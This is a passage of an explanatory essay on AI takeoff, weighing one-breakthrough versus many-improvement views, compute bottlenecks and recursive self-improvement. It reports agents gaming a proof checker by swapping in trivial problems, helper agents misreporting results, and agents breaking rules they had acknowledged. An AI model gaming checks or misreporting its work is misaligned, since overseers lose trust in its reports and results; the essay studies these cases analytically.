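Using more recent figures from inside AI companies, Naam estimates that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take staff about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Naam raised OpenAI's own figure to account for ambiguous or impossible requests and faulty tools. Estimates based on METR's scale would be 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI.

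Part of this gap arises because METR times people who are new to a project, and they might need up to ten times as long as an expert who already knows it. That still leaves a factor of three or four unexplained. Real requests are often vague and depend on other people's work, and staff may hand over harder tasks as models improve, which would keep the measured horizon down. Naam is a commentator arguing against fast forecasts, and the data come from the companies themselves, but these are among the few figures on tasks that people needed done.

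### Reasoning, memory, judgement or carelessness

Carelessness causes a sizeable minority of failures. Sinha and colleagues examined failed attempts on three tests of agents and estimated how many resembled self-conditioning, in which an agent repeats its earlier mistakes. The share was about 20% for questions that require research with tools, 33% for online shopping and 48% for household tasks in a text-based simulation. These estimates are rough because it is often unclear which step was wrong. Checking can also catch careless errors. In the research projects, helper agents misreported results five times, and the agent in charge caught every case.

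Memory was a problem too. The research agents acknowledged rules about page limits and exploration time, then broke them, probably because the instructions got lost when the software condensed the history. But a software fault wiped one agent's working context 14 times and the other's only five, and their papers were about equally poor, which suggests that lost context wasn't the main cause of the poor quality. Notes aren't always enough either. Kirgis and colleagues cite an experiment by Epoch AI in which leading models kept notes on a complex board game and still didn't improve over 30 attempts.

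The worst failures were decisions about what to try, how much evidence was enough and when to start again. Kirgis and colleagues attribute these mainly to poor judgement and a lack of creativity, but some of the team call them failures of reasoning and logic. The evidence doesn't settle this. Concluding that no method can work because six have failed is bad reasoning. But the AI reviewers had identified the main faults in the papers, and the agents gave those objections no more weight than minor ones.

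If general reasoning includes making plans, it also includes knowing when to abandon them, and poor reasoning is still holding agents back. If it means only solving well-stated problems whose answers can be checked, models do it extremely well, but the judgement needed for open-ended work hasn't come easily with it. Developers might be able to train that judgement with rewards from AI reviewers. Kirgis and colleagues can't tell whether this would work, because both papers reviewed in their study were bad, and a reviewer that rejects everything would have given the same verdicts.

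Applying the method of Sinha and colleagues to real research could show how much judgement matters. A person would make the few important decisions about what to try and when to stop, and an agent would do everything else. Something like this already happens at Anthropic. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that a METR investigation found AI was speeding up research there largely as an assistant to human researchers. This fits the view that agents mainly lack judgement, but the researchers also contribute their memory of earlier projects, so the finding doesn't isolate the cause.

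## Whether general intelligence rests on one discovery or many

If agents lack both memory and judgement, developers may have to solve each problem separately. Some researchers instead expect a single discovery to supply most of the missing abilities at once. Their main evidence is that something similar seems to have happened to our ancestors. Others think intelligence comes from many separate improvements, so no single breakthrough would make the rest easy.

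### From chimpanzees to people

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and an early writer on the dangers of AI, has long argued from the difference between chimpanzees and humans. Their lineages split about six million years ago, leaving little time for natural selection to redesign the brain. The human brain is about three times as large as a chimpanzee's but has the same main parts. Yet humans can build nuclear power stations, while chimpanzees can't do even a tenth of what that requires.

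Evolution selected humans for skills like chipping handaxes and outwitting rivals, but the resulting brain could also handle the physics, chemistry and metallurgy needed for nuclear engineering. Yudkowsky concludes that a small change in design can produce many abilities at once, and that AI developers may come across a similar change.

This conclusion also requires that the change in the brain itself produced the achievements and that AI development is enough like evolution for the jump to happen again. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, examined the argument in *Continuing the takeoffs debate* and moved only slightly towards expecting very fast progress.

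Culture may explain much of the difference. Our species is about 300,000 years old, but people with much the same brains as ours took up farming only about 12,000 years ago. In 2007 Esther Herrmann and colleagues gave the same tests to chimpanzees, orangutans and two-year-old children. The children were about as good as the chimpanzees at tasks involving space, quantity and cause, but much better at learning from others. Children later become far better at all of these tasks, but by then they have also had years of teaching.

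A toy calculation shows how much a talent for learning from others could matter. If each generation discovers 10 useful things and passes on a share s of everything it knows, the total eventually settles at 10/(1 − s). Among equally inventive groups, one that passes on half its knowledge ends up with 20 useful things, one that passes on 90% has 100, and one that passes on 99% has 1,000.

This weakens the case for a single core of reasoning, but a small biological change could still have caused the improvement in passing on knowledge. A commenter on Ngo's *Are there simple changes to chimps (or other animals) that would make them much better at accumulating culture?* thinks such simple changes probably existed, and evolution was slow to find them because it favours only what helps immediately. An ape gains little from being good at learning from others if its companions know nothing worth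 learning. Engineers can plan ahead, so they may be less likely than evolution to miss such a change at first and then improve suddenly once they find it.

Language models start with much of humanity's accumulated knowledge, so they can't repeat the jump that people made by acquiring it. They might make another jump if they began to pass on what they learned from experience. On this reading, continual learning, rather than better reasoning, would be the closest equivalent of the change in our ancestors.

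### Bostrom's scale

The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes a related argument in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, using an image from Yudkowsky. A dull person and Einstein would be very close together on a scale of intelligence that included mice and every possible machine, because their brains are almost the same in size and structure. People tend to think of the two as opposite extremes.

Suppose a mouse scores 10 on this scale, a dull person 100 and Einstein 102, and AI improves by 5 points a year. AI would take 18 years to get from the mouse to the dull person, then less than five months to pass Einstein. Observers who watched only the human range would see almost no progress for years and then a sudden leap.

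These numbers are invented, and nobody knows how to replace them with real ones. The argument assumes a single scale with meaningful distances, which factor analyses of test scores don't provide. It also assumes that progress doesn't slow down near the human level, where developers run out of human examples to train on.

AI has moved through the range of human ability slowly in some fields and quickly in others. A program called Mac Hack played in amateur chess tournaments in 1967, but a computer didn't beat the world champion in a match until 30 years later. In research mathematics, models mastered FrontierMath's hardest tier within 14 months of its launch. Mathematics may be a better guide to present systems, because the mathematics models learned from data, whereas the chess programs improved largely through faster hardware and hand-written knowledge.

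### Byrnes's undiscovered method

Steven Byrnes argues in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025) that general intelligence rests on a single discovery, a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" that nobody has found yet and that language models lack. He doubts that a model can learn how to learn by imitating people. His evidence for a simple core is the human cortex, the brain's outer layer, which he describes as a largely uniform learning system made of about 100 million repeating units. Its design has to fit in a small genome, yet people with this one design invented farming, science and computers.

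A machine with such a core wouldn't need a research project for each new job. People get better at operating an unfamiliar robot by remote control within hours, and Byrnes expects the machine to do the same. In his view, the machine would itself serve as good robotics software, so nobody would need to invent any afterwards. This is close to the strongest form of the third part of the bottleneck claim. But his core is a method of learning, and reasoning is only one of its products, so his view is nearer to Sutskever's than to the claim that reasoning is the bottleneck.

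Byrnes expects the remaining work to be very small. He guesses that a single gaming graphics card could train a human-level system from scratch, using a thousandth of the compute that went into language models in 2022. He thinks 0 to 30 person-years of research would take the new method from its first impressive result to superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at essentially everything. He contrasts this with the forecast *AI 2027*, which implies millions of person-years for the same progress.

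Part of his reasoning is that language models become useful early because they copy people. A system that has to work everything out for itself might be of little use until it was nearly as capable as a person, and by then it would be close to superintelligence. That would leave little time between the first signs of success and the final result.

Even if general intelligence has a simple core, developing it could still take a long time. Someone could probably explain the essentials of a modern language model in about 30 pages, but researchers needed many years to develop those ideas into today's systems. Decades of research on the cortex have produced dozens of conflicting theories and only toy simulations, which suggests that something important remains undiscovered but gives little reason to expect it to be simple.

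Byrnes admits that very profitable inventions rarely go unnoticed for long. He offers a few exceptions, such as suitcases with wheels, and points out that the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, remains unproven despite a million-dollar prize. He believes language models will never reach superintelligence, but doesn't argue for this in the essay. He estimates that the new method is roughly 5 to 25 years away.

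### Hanson and the thousands of small insights

Robin Hanson, the economist who devised the lock puzzle, took the opposite side in a 2008 debate with Yudkowsky, later published as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, by the blogger Scott Alexander, compares the future Hanson expected to the Industrial Revolution, when gears led to the steam engine, which led to railways, and many inventors added improvements over decades.

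Hanson's test case was Douglas Engelbart, a computer scientist who in 1962 proposed building computer tools that would help his team build better tools. In 1968 the team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. Engelbart had grasped many of the key ideas decades early, yet his team did not become radically more productive, even at improving its own tools. It lost most of its funding in the early 1970s. Hanson concluded that most tools need a few big insights and also thousands of small ones from a large community of builders and users.

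Yudkowsky thought that Engelbart failed because his improvements did too little to help produce further ones. Better software didn't give the engineers better brains, whereas an AI could redesign the system that does the designing. The distinction is fair, but it doesn't show that intelligence depends on one discovery, because an AI made of a thousand parts could also improve itself.

Hanson also stressed how much an intelligent system has to know, and he praised Cyc in a post called "I Heart Cyc". Language models have since turned out to need an enormous amount of human knowledge, as Hanson expected, but they learn it from text with a single method.

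Belova, Kansal and colleagues (2026), in *An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI*, propose a modern version built from many parts. A small general model would split each request among specialist models. For a question about a new drug, it might use one model trained in biochemistry and another in law. Belova and colleagues argue that large models reason deeply only in subjects like mathematics and programming, which already have precise concepts and rules, so developers should first write down similar ones for other fields. Like the router described earlier, their system is weak when a problem belongs to no specialist. It could use much less energy, but so far the leading general models have improved without being split up.

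### Christiano's weaker versions

In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano gives a more general reason to expect gradual progress. A slightly worse version of something is easier to build, so someone usually builds it first. A slightly worse version of a very powerful AI would already transform the economy, so growth would speed up before the full version arrived.

His proposed test is whether world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years would require growth of about 19% a year, compared with roughly 3% now. Neither doubling has happened, so his test has not yet settled the disagreement.

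Christiano responds to the chimpanzee argument by saying that evolution selected chimpanzees for survival and reproduction, not usefulness, and that general ability became important only late. AI companies constantly select for usefulness, so he expects them to find the partly useful versions that evolution skipped.

Yudkowsky replied in a 2021 discussion that a forerunner with 95% of the technology might not have even 10% of the effect. One of his examples was the first nuclear reactor, built at the University of Chicago in 1942. An hour before it succeeded, the reactor was almost identical but couldn't sustain a reaction. If each neutron releases k more on average, one neutron leads to a total of 1/(1 − k) neutrons, the same formula as for knowledge passed between generations. The total is 10 when k is 0.9 and 100 when k is 0.99, and the reaction sustains itself when k reaches 1.

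The example shows that smooth progress in a technology can produce a sudden change in its effects, so Yudkowsky is right that forerunners don't guarantee gradual effects. But physicists could measure k as they built the pile and predict when it would reach 1, and nobody has found a comparable quantity for intelligence. Yudkowsky would need evidence of a threshold to show that a sudden jump is more likely than gradual change.

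### The record of machine learning

Older evidence mostly favours many small steps. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) describes a 2013 study by Katja Grace of algorithms for chess, Go, physics simulation and two kinds of mathematical problem. Better algorithms had contributed roughly 50 to 100 percent as much as better hardware, mostly through small improvements that accumulated fairly smoothly over the years. Grace considered her figures optimistic because people are more likely to measure fields that are improving quickly.

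According to an influential 2024 estimate, a developer building a language model with 2023 algorithms would need 22,000 times less compute to match a given result than one using 2012 algorithms. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to trace this gain by removing improvements from a small network and measuring how much more compute it then needed.

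Most of the improvements, taken singly, cut the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Their effects also overlapped, so together they cut it by a factor of only 7.9, rather than the 21.7 that multiplying the separate gains would give. To explain the rest of the savings, Gundlach and colleagues trained networks of several sizes and found that one change, the switch from the LSTM to the Transformer, mattered more as compute increased. The LSTM is an older network that reads text in order and carries a running memory, while the Transformer lets each word draw directly on all the earlier ones. Google researchers introduced the Transformer in 2017, and nearly all large language models now use some version of it.

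The second large change came in 2022, when DeepMind found that developers had been making their networks too big for the amount of training text. The table gives the estimated gains at 2023 compute levels. Because the gains multiply, the shares are calculated from their logarithms.

| Change | Efficiency gain | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer | 352 times | 72% |
| Better balance of network size and data | 3.7 times | 16% |
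| Smaller improvements | 2.6 times | 12% |
| All together | About 3,360 times | 100% |

The total is 6.5 times smaller than the original estimate. Even if small improvements accounted for the entire gap, the two large changes would still explain about 72% of the progress.

These figures rely on a long extrapolation. The largest network in the experiments had 29 million parameters, and the 2023 compute level is more than a million times the level where the fitted curves begin. Slightly different curves would give very different multipliers. Gundlach and colleagues also didn't test training data experimentally, and they concede that newer datasets could matter more. In September 2026, Patel and a co-author went further and argued that progress in pretraining comes mostly from better data. If so, much of that progress would be the slow accumulation of content that Hanson had in mind.

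Gundlach and colleagues' result also implies that steady growth in efficiency is weak evidence for many small discoveries. Suppose a new method's advantage over an old one doubles with every tenfold increase in compute. After a millionfold increase, its advantage is 64 times as large, even though nobody has invented anything in the meantime. Someone who compared each year's models with the old method would see steady algorithmic progress. In one such comparison, the same series of models improves by 63% a year relative to LSTMs and not at all relative to ordinary Transformers.

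This helps Yudkowsky and Byrnes, because one change of method apparently did more than all the small improvements together. But the Transformer at first brought only a modest improvement in machine translation, not superhuman ability, and the first reasoning models came seven years later, after larger networks and new training methods. It also reused several recent inventions, including attention, which lets a network draw on other words as it processes each one and was already used in translation systems. The Transformer can be counted as one discovery or as the last of several, depending on whether one includes those earlier inventions.

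The result counts more strongly against Byrnes's expectation that very little compute will be enough. For a training run of 10^16 operations, tiny by current standards, a decade of better algorithms may have reduced the compute needed by only a factor of 20, less than the factor of 32 that chips would gain under Moore's law. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) also accepts that algorithmic progress has mainly benefited large training runs, and considers an extreme case in which better algorithms help only developers with enough compute to use them. Byrnes could reply that a completely different method need not follow the same pattern. That is possible, but then the record of machine learning offers little support for his expectation either.

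### The arrival of reasoning models

Reasoning models are the most direct test, since their developers set out to add reasoning, the ability that the bottleneck claim treats as central. The simple change of rewarding correct answers was enough to make R1-Zero good at competition mathematics. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the shift to reasoning models improved performance about as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining compute would, although the models cost much more to run. This is a large gain for one change, but far smaller than their figure for the Transformer.

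DeepSeek's failed attempts with smaller networks suggest that the change worked only because so much was already in place. A weaker version, prompting models to think step by step, had also come first, as Christiano would expect. Competitors soon caught up with o1, so whatever OpenAI had discovered did not give it a lasting lead.

*Real AGI*, a forum post from around the time of o1's release, treats human intelligence as several capacities that help one another, including reasoning, reflection, autonomy and continuous learning. It argues that each is fairly easy to add once a language model exists, which would make the language model, rather than reasoning, the main bottleneck. In the comments, the post's author cites o1 as evidence that reasoning was straightforward to add after GPT-4.

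Commenters objected that connecting separate systems is often harder than it looks, and that agency takes more than text prediction and a few tricks. Two years later, the post looks right about reasoning but too optimistic about learning, which it also described as easy to add. Better reasoning helped models do routine steps and explore unfamiliar games, but it did not by itself give them lasting memory or good research judgement.

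Byrnes can accept all of this because he thinks language models never had the core of intelligence. Only their successes, therefore, could count against his view. He predicts, for example, that they will never found a company and grow it to a billion dollars a year in revenue without human help. If a language model did that, it would seriously weaken his case for a separate discovery.

### What researchers expect from scaling

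The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a leading scientific society, published the best-known survey on this question in its March 2025 panel report on the future of AI research. About two-thirds of the 475 respondents were academics. 76% of respondents said that "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce AGI.

The survey question was vague and covered more than large language models, though people often quote the result as a verdict on them. A respondent could reasonably count reinforcement learning on long tasks as either a current approach or a new one. We also can't tell from the answers whether respondents thought one discovery was missing or dozens. Byrnes and Hanson could both have chosen "very unlikely", for opposite reasons. The survey came before most of the progress of 2025 and 2026, so the same people might answer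 differently now.

In 2022, Julian Michael and colleagues asked language-processing researchers a more precise question, which was whether scaled-up versions of existing techniques would be enough to solve any important practical problem in the field, given the compute and data that could exist this century. 17% agreed, although respondents had guessed that 47% would. ChatGPT appeared a few months later. Larger networks have since solved many of the field's standard problems, but with the help of new training methods, so it is still unclear whether the majority was wrong.

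Surveys about when general intelligence will arrive don't show whether it rests on one discovery or many. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report drafted mainly by language models and checked by people, cites a 2023 survey of published AI researchers. The survey's median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047, 13 years earlier than in the survey a year before. Rewording such questions can move the answers by 10 to 15 years.

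If the AAAI respondents had similar expectations about dates, many of them must have expected the missing ideas within a few decades. Some prominent researchers, including LeCun and Sutskever, are already working on that assumption, although Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* finds little hard evidence that scaling is about to stop working.

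## How hard scaling would be after general reasoning

The fourth part of the bottleneck claim is that once a system can reason generally, only scaling remains. To test this, suppose that a company has built AGI at roughly the median human level and now wants artificial superintelligence (ASI). For Genewein and colleagues, ASI should reliably beat tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who have spent ten years on one problem with the technology of 2010, and need perhaps a tenth of the time.

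### Four routes and seven obstacles

Genewein and colleagues describe four routes from AGI to artificial superintelligence. Developers could give the same kind of system more compute, data and parameters, find a new kind of algorithm, or organise many AGIs into something like a company or a market. The fourth route is recursive self-improvement, in which AI would speed up AI research and produce better AI researchers, which would speed it up again. Developers could follow these routes at the same time.

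A new kind of algorithm wouldn't count as scaling. Recursive self-improvement is a mixed case, because people might only have to pay for the compute while the machines invented new methods. A company could therefore reach ASI without further human discoveries, even if scaling alone weren't enough.

The table lists the seven obstacles that Genewein and colleagues consider plausible and what they think could counter each one.

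| Obstacle | How it could slow progress | What could counter it |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Good training data grows too slowly | Simulations, data generated by models, methods that need less data |
| Money and natural resources | Investment, chips and energy can't keep growing fast enough | Revenue from AI, greater efficiency, large construction programmes |
| Limits of neural networks | Pretrained networks can't reach AGI, even with extra training and tools | More research, partly by AI |
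| Harder research | The easy discoveries run out | AI researchers that choose better experiments and cost less to run |
| Abstraction barrier | Systems trained on human concepts can't form new ones | Larger groups of AIs, learning by interacting with the world |
| Evaluation | Nobody can quickly and reliably score general ability above the human level | AI that writes tests and helps people judge |
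| Deliberate slowdown | Accidents, misuse or public opposition lead to limits on development | Economic pressure and international competition |

They leave open how large each obstacle is. The limits of neural networks matter less here, because those limits would stop developers before they reached AGI.

To illustrate the abstraction barrier, Genewein and colleagues imagine a model trained on as much text as today's models, but containing only the science known before Newton. They think it very unlikely that the model could work out general relativity, because it would lack concepts like calculus and electromagnetism. That seems right, but no single person of that time could have done it either. It took many scientists centuries of building on one another's results, so the example doesn't show that a large group of AIs would fail.

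The evaluation problem has already appeared on a small scale. Genewein and colleagues cite a 2026 case study by Paglieri and others, in which agents tried to prove increasingly hard conjectures at a simulated conference. One agent found a bug in the automatic proof checker that let it replace a problem with a trivial one, and the trick soon spread. Other agents pointed out the cheating and eventually organised a boycott. More compute would have produced more false proofs until somebody fixed the checker.

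Ding and Wang (2026), in *Grounded Scaling*, reply that many of these obstacles are one problem, a shortage of results that can be checked against the real world, and that compute can't supply these results. They propose giving agents more predictable places to work, and argue that commercial supply platforms suit this well because a payment either clears or doesn't. Both work for Alibaba, which runs such platforms, and the advantage they claim still needs testing. Their diagnosis, though, fits the record of reasoning models, which improved fastest where a program could check the answer.

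### What tenfold growth means

The case for rapid scaling starts from three trends of the past decade. Each year, a dollar has bought about 1.5 times as much computing power, companies have spent about 2.5 times as much on hardware, and better algorithms have cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of about 3. Multiplied together, these trends imply that effective compute has grown 11.25-fold a year, which Genewein and colleagues round down to 10. Effective compute adjusts for better algorithms, so halving the compute a result needs counts the same as doubling the number of chips.

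| Trends that continue | Growth in a year | Growth in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware, investment and algorithms | About 10 times | 10 billion times |
| Hardware and algorithms | About 4 times | 1 million times |
| Hardware alone | 1.5 times | 58 times |

Investment is the hardest of these to sustain. If companies spent $500 billion in one year and multiplied their spending by 2.5 every year after that, within six years they would be spending about as much as the world economy produces in a year.

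Even with flat investment, the cost of running a fixed workload would fall by a factor of at least 4 a year (1.5 × 3 is 4.5, rounded down). A job that needs $1 billion of compute today would cost about $250,000 in six years, $15,000 in eight and just under $1,000 in ten. The price of reaching a fixed benchmark score has fallen even faster since 2023, by a factor of 5 to 13 a year in estimates cited by Genewein and colleagues, though competition between sellers explains some of the drop.

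This is a strong argument that today's best AI work will become cheap, even if no model improves. It is a weaker argument for ASI, because ability grows much more slowly than effective compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, a September 2026 paper led by Tom Cunningham of METR, uses an estimate that implies a gain of about 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index for each tenfold increase in effective compute. That is slightly less than the gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8. On this scale, exponential growth in compute has produced roughly steady progress, and nobody knows how many points separate AGI from ASI.

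### Copies of a human-level system

Even if individual systems stopped improving at the human level, scaling might still be enough because a company could make copies, as Gubrud pointed out. Digital copies keep the original's memories, can share what they learn and run faster than people. Suppose a company runs 1,000 copies at ten times human speed. Each copy works 168 hours a week instead of 40, so together they do the work of about 42,000 people. If effective compute grew tenfold each year, the company could run a million copies three years later.

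Genewein and colleagues find it hard to deny that millions or billions of such copies, each running far faster than a person, would amount to ASI. They also expect AIs to be easier to organise than people. An AI chief executive could in principle talk to every worker directly, while a human one needs layers of managers.

However, 42,000 typical people can't do everything that 42,000 experts can. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, points out that standard models of economic growth let quantity replace quality without limit, so they imply that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible. The problem would be smaller for real AGIs, since they would be superhuman at many tasks, but it would remain on tasks where they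 were only average.

Copies of one model also tend to share its blind spots, and adding more copies can't correct a mistake they all make. Human organisations gain a lot from specialists who know different things. Genewein and colleagues leave open how much a group of near-identical models could gain in the same way. Developers could train the copies in different jobs, but this would require the lasting learning that current models lack.

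### Experiments as well as thought

The main objection to a quick takeoff is that AI research needs experiments as well as thought. A researcher has to train a network to find out whether a new training method works, and this uses compute. More AI researchers would produce more ideas without adding any chips to test them.

Economists describe such situations with a production function that has a constant elasticity of substitution:

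F = (γ × K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ) × L^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

F is research output, K is the compute available for experiments, L is the amount of thinking and γ is the weight on experiments. The elasticity, σ, measures how easily thinking can replace experiments. When σ is 1, the formula becomes K^γ × L^(1−γ).

Suppose the two weights are equal and K, L and F all start at 1. If σ is 0.5, all the exponents become −1, and the formula simplifies to F = 1/(0.5/K + 0.5/L). If thinking (L) then grows without limit while K stays at 1, 0.5/L approaches zero and output approaches 2. If σ is 1, output is √K × √L, so 100 times the thinking gives 10 times the output.

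| Elasticity | Output with 10 times the thinking | Output with 100 times | Output with unlimited thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | No limit |
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | No limit |

An elasticity of 0 gives the minimum rule from the earlier toy calculation, and an elasticity of 1 gives a form of the product rule. Any elasticity below 1 limits how far extra thinking can raise output, but the limit may be high. With equal weights and an elasticity of 0.8, the limit is 16 times the original output, which would be an enormous change in the pace of research. The exact elasticity therefore matters a great deal.

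### What AI companies' spending suggests

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) tries to estimate the elasticity from the choices OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek made between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers over this period. If companies can easily replace researchers with compute, they should have responded by using far more compute per researcher. At an elasticity of 2, halving the relative price of compute should quadruple the amount used per researcher, while at 0.5 it should raise it by only 41%.

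Their first calculation gave an elasticity of 2.58, which would mean that thinking can easily replace compute. Their second gave −0.10, which is impossible in theory but statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra thinking achieves nothing without more experiments.

The two calculations give different results because they measure experiments differently. The first counts raw compute. The second assumes that useful experiments must be close in size to the leading models, so it divides research compute by the compute used to train those models. If the price of compute falls to a tenth while the leading models grow to need 100 times as much, a full-scale experiment costs ten times as much as before. Over the period, companies spent a growing share of their research budgets on compute. The first measure implies that they were switching to compute because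 it had become cheaper, while the second implies that they kept buying it even though it had become more expensive, as they would if they couldn't do without it.

The right measure depends on how much researchers can learn about a large model from a small experiment. Better reasoners might learn more from small experiments, or choose them more carefully, which would relax the limit. Whitfill and Wu treat this skill as fixed in their estimates.

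The data can't settle the question, because they consist of only 27 yearly observations from four companies, with many wages estimated from job advertisements and similar sources. Whitfill and Wu also assumed that research used a third as much compute as training for every company and year. The second measure treats the number of full-scale experiments as constant, although that number is one of the quantities of interest. Even the first result is fragile. Whitfill and Wu describe their checks as qualitatively similar, but calculating compute prices differently lowered the estimate from 2.58 to 0.89, and a value below 1 would restore the ceiling.

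They also work out what each case implies for recursive self-improvement. In their model, algorithms improve at a rate proportional to A^φ × F^λ, where A is the quality of the algorithms, φ reflects whether past progress makes further progress easier or harder, and λ allows for duplicated work. Once AI can replace human researchers, better algorithms also increase the amount of thinking. If the elasticity is above 1, progress becomes explosive when φ + λ is more than 1. If it is exactly 1 and the weights are equal, φ + λ/2 must be more than 1. If it is below 1, φ alone must be more than 1.

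For example, if φ is 0.5 and λ is 0.7, the sum is 1.2 in the first case and 0.85 in the second, so progress explodes only in the first. Whitfill and Wu consider a φ above 1 fairly implausible, because progress would then explode even with a constant number of human researchers. If experiments are a bottleneck in their sense, an explosion from software alone is therefore unlikely, however well the machines reason.

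### Rising research difficulty

Research also tends to get harder as a field matures. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimated in 2020 that keeping up Moore's law, the doubling of transistors on a chip at regular intervals, takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the 1970s. Genewein and colleagues reply that the number of AI systems doing research could grow much faster than the number of human researchers. If a company's effective compute grew tenfold a year, it could run 18 times as many of these systems after about 15 months. If investment stayed flat and effective compute grew fourfold a year, it would take about 25 months. These estimates cover only the thinking, and the larger workforce would still need somewhere to run its experiments.

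AI progress already depends on rapidly growing research effort. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* assumes that algorithmic efficiency and research inputs both triple every year, which implies that each doubling of total past research roughly doubles efficiency. If research effort adds up over time and inputs stopped growing today, the next tripling of efficiency would take about 1.8 years, the one after that 5.5 years and the third 16 years. Keeping the present pace without more staff or chips would require AI to supply all the growth in effort that companies now get by adding them.

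### Whether the loop sustains itself

The same paper estimates how much improvements in AI must boost AI research for progress to keep accelerating with a fixed number of people and chips. Gaining one point on the Epoch Capabilities Index takes about 15% more effective compute. If research effort turns into better algorithms at the one-for-one rate above, each point must make research at least 15% more productive, or each round of improvement will be smaller than the last.

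The paper estimates the current strength from the 16-point gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic's staff have reported that Claude makes them about four times as productive. If AI gave them no benefit at the start, their productivity rose by about 9% a point, well short of the 15% the condition requires. At 15% a point, the gain would have been roughly tenfold.

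The real figure is probably lower than 9%, because people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them and staff time is only one input to research. In a METR survey, technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which is only 2 to 4% a point when averaged over 16 points. But an average can hide a recent rise. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months. That shows how much the company values the help, though it doesn't measure the results. Cunningham and his co-authors conclude that the loop doesn't yet sustain itself but seems to be getting stronger.

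Anthropic has tried to measure the change directly. It sorted its model development work into 378 categories, weighted each by the staff time it takes and rated how far AI had automated each one. In September 2026 it reported that Claude "leads" 26% of the work under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The rise is very fast, but Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings and hasn't published the list of tasks. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, development would go 1/0.74, or 1.35, times as fast, far short of quadrupling the pace. AI also helps with the remaining work, so the actual gain could be larger.

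Tadepalli extrapolates recent trends and reaches a less definite conclusion. In this model, AI must both become able to do a growing share of research tasks and do more work with the same compute. If only the share grows, a fixed number of chips has to cover more tasks, with no increase in the total AI workforce. Where only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people limit overall progress.

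Tadepalli estimates that each doubling of past research makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, just above the 2 needed for sustained acceleration. The share of tasks that AI can do must also grow fast enough, and it seems to be doing so comfortably. Both conditions held in 49% of 200,000 simulations with different plausible inputs. Tadepalli warns against treating this as the probability of an intelligence explosion, because it depends on the ranges chosen for the inputs. The more reliable finding is that efficiency was the weaker of the two conditions in 80% of the simulations.

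Two assumptions make this result optimistic. The model leaves out the compute needed for experiments, so the limit that worries Whitfill and Wu would add to the other two. It also infers which research tasks AI can do from the growth of time horizons, which assumes that long tasks differ from short ones only in length. The research agents that gave up on good ideas too early suggest that some tasks also require judgement, and people might have to keep doing those for longer than the model implies.

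A loop can also sustain itself for a while and then stop, which *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* calls a growth spurt. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each use half the compute, and AI can improve only one. Even if AI cut that process's compute to zero, the total would only halve. The paper predicts that AI will help most with improvements that are easy to check, such as making code run faster on a chip. But code that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast, whereas some other kinds of algorithm have improved by factors of thousands.

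The resulting acceleration might also be narrow. Machines could become extremely good at optimising software and proving theorems while making slow progress in jobs where results are hard to judge. This could change if an AI looking for better benchmark scores happened to discover a method of learning efficiently after deployment. Progress would then depend again on a new method, although one discovered by a machine.

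### Data, power and chips

Without a self-sustaining loop, progress after AGI would depend on data and hardware continuing to grow. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that developers will exhaust the supply of high-quality human text later this decade. Training models repeatedly on their own unfiltered output can make them worse. But a model can use extra compute to improve its answers, and developers can train the next model on the best of them, much as AlphaZero learned from games it played against itself. This works where there is a way to tell better answers from worse ones. For many other jobs, someone would still have to collect the data.

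Doubling the number of processors in a very large system can less than double the useful work, because processors can spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from other chips. Better designs may help, but AI can't speed up chip manufacturing as freely as it can speed up coding. These limits haven't yet stopped the expansion of the world's total AI computing capacity, which has been growing about 3.3-fold a year, according to an estimate in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*.

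Power and public consent may be harder to get. The same paper reports that local opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026. Cancellations over three years came to $85 billion, a small part of the industry's total plans, but opposition could grow as data centres get larger and more numerous.

AI companies could pay for their own expansion if they earned enough. Their revenue has grown about threefold a year, though outside investors still provide most of the funds. The wider economy has been slower to benefit. In a survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine out of ten said AI had made no difference to their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. An AGI should be worth far more than the systems those firms were using, so the survey is poor evidence about AGI's economic effects. But companies would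 need the money before they could buy more chips, and the power stations to run them would take years to build.

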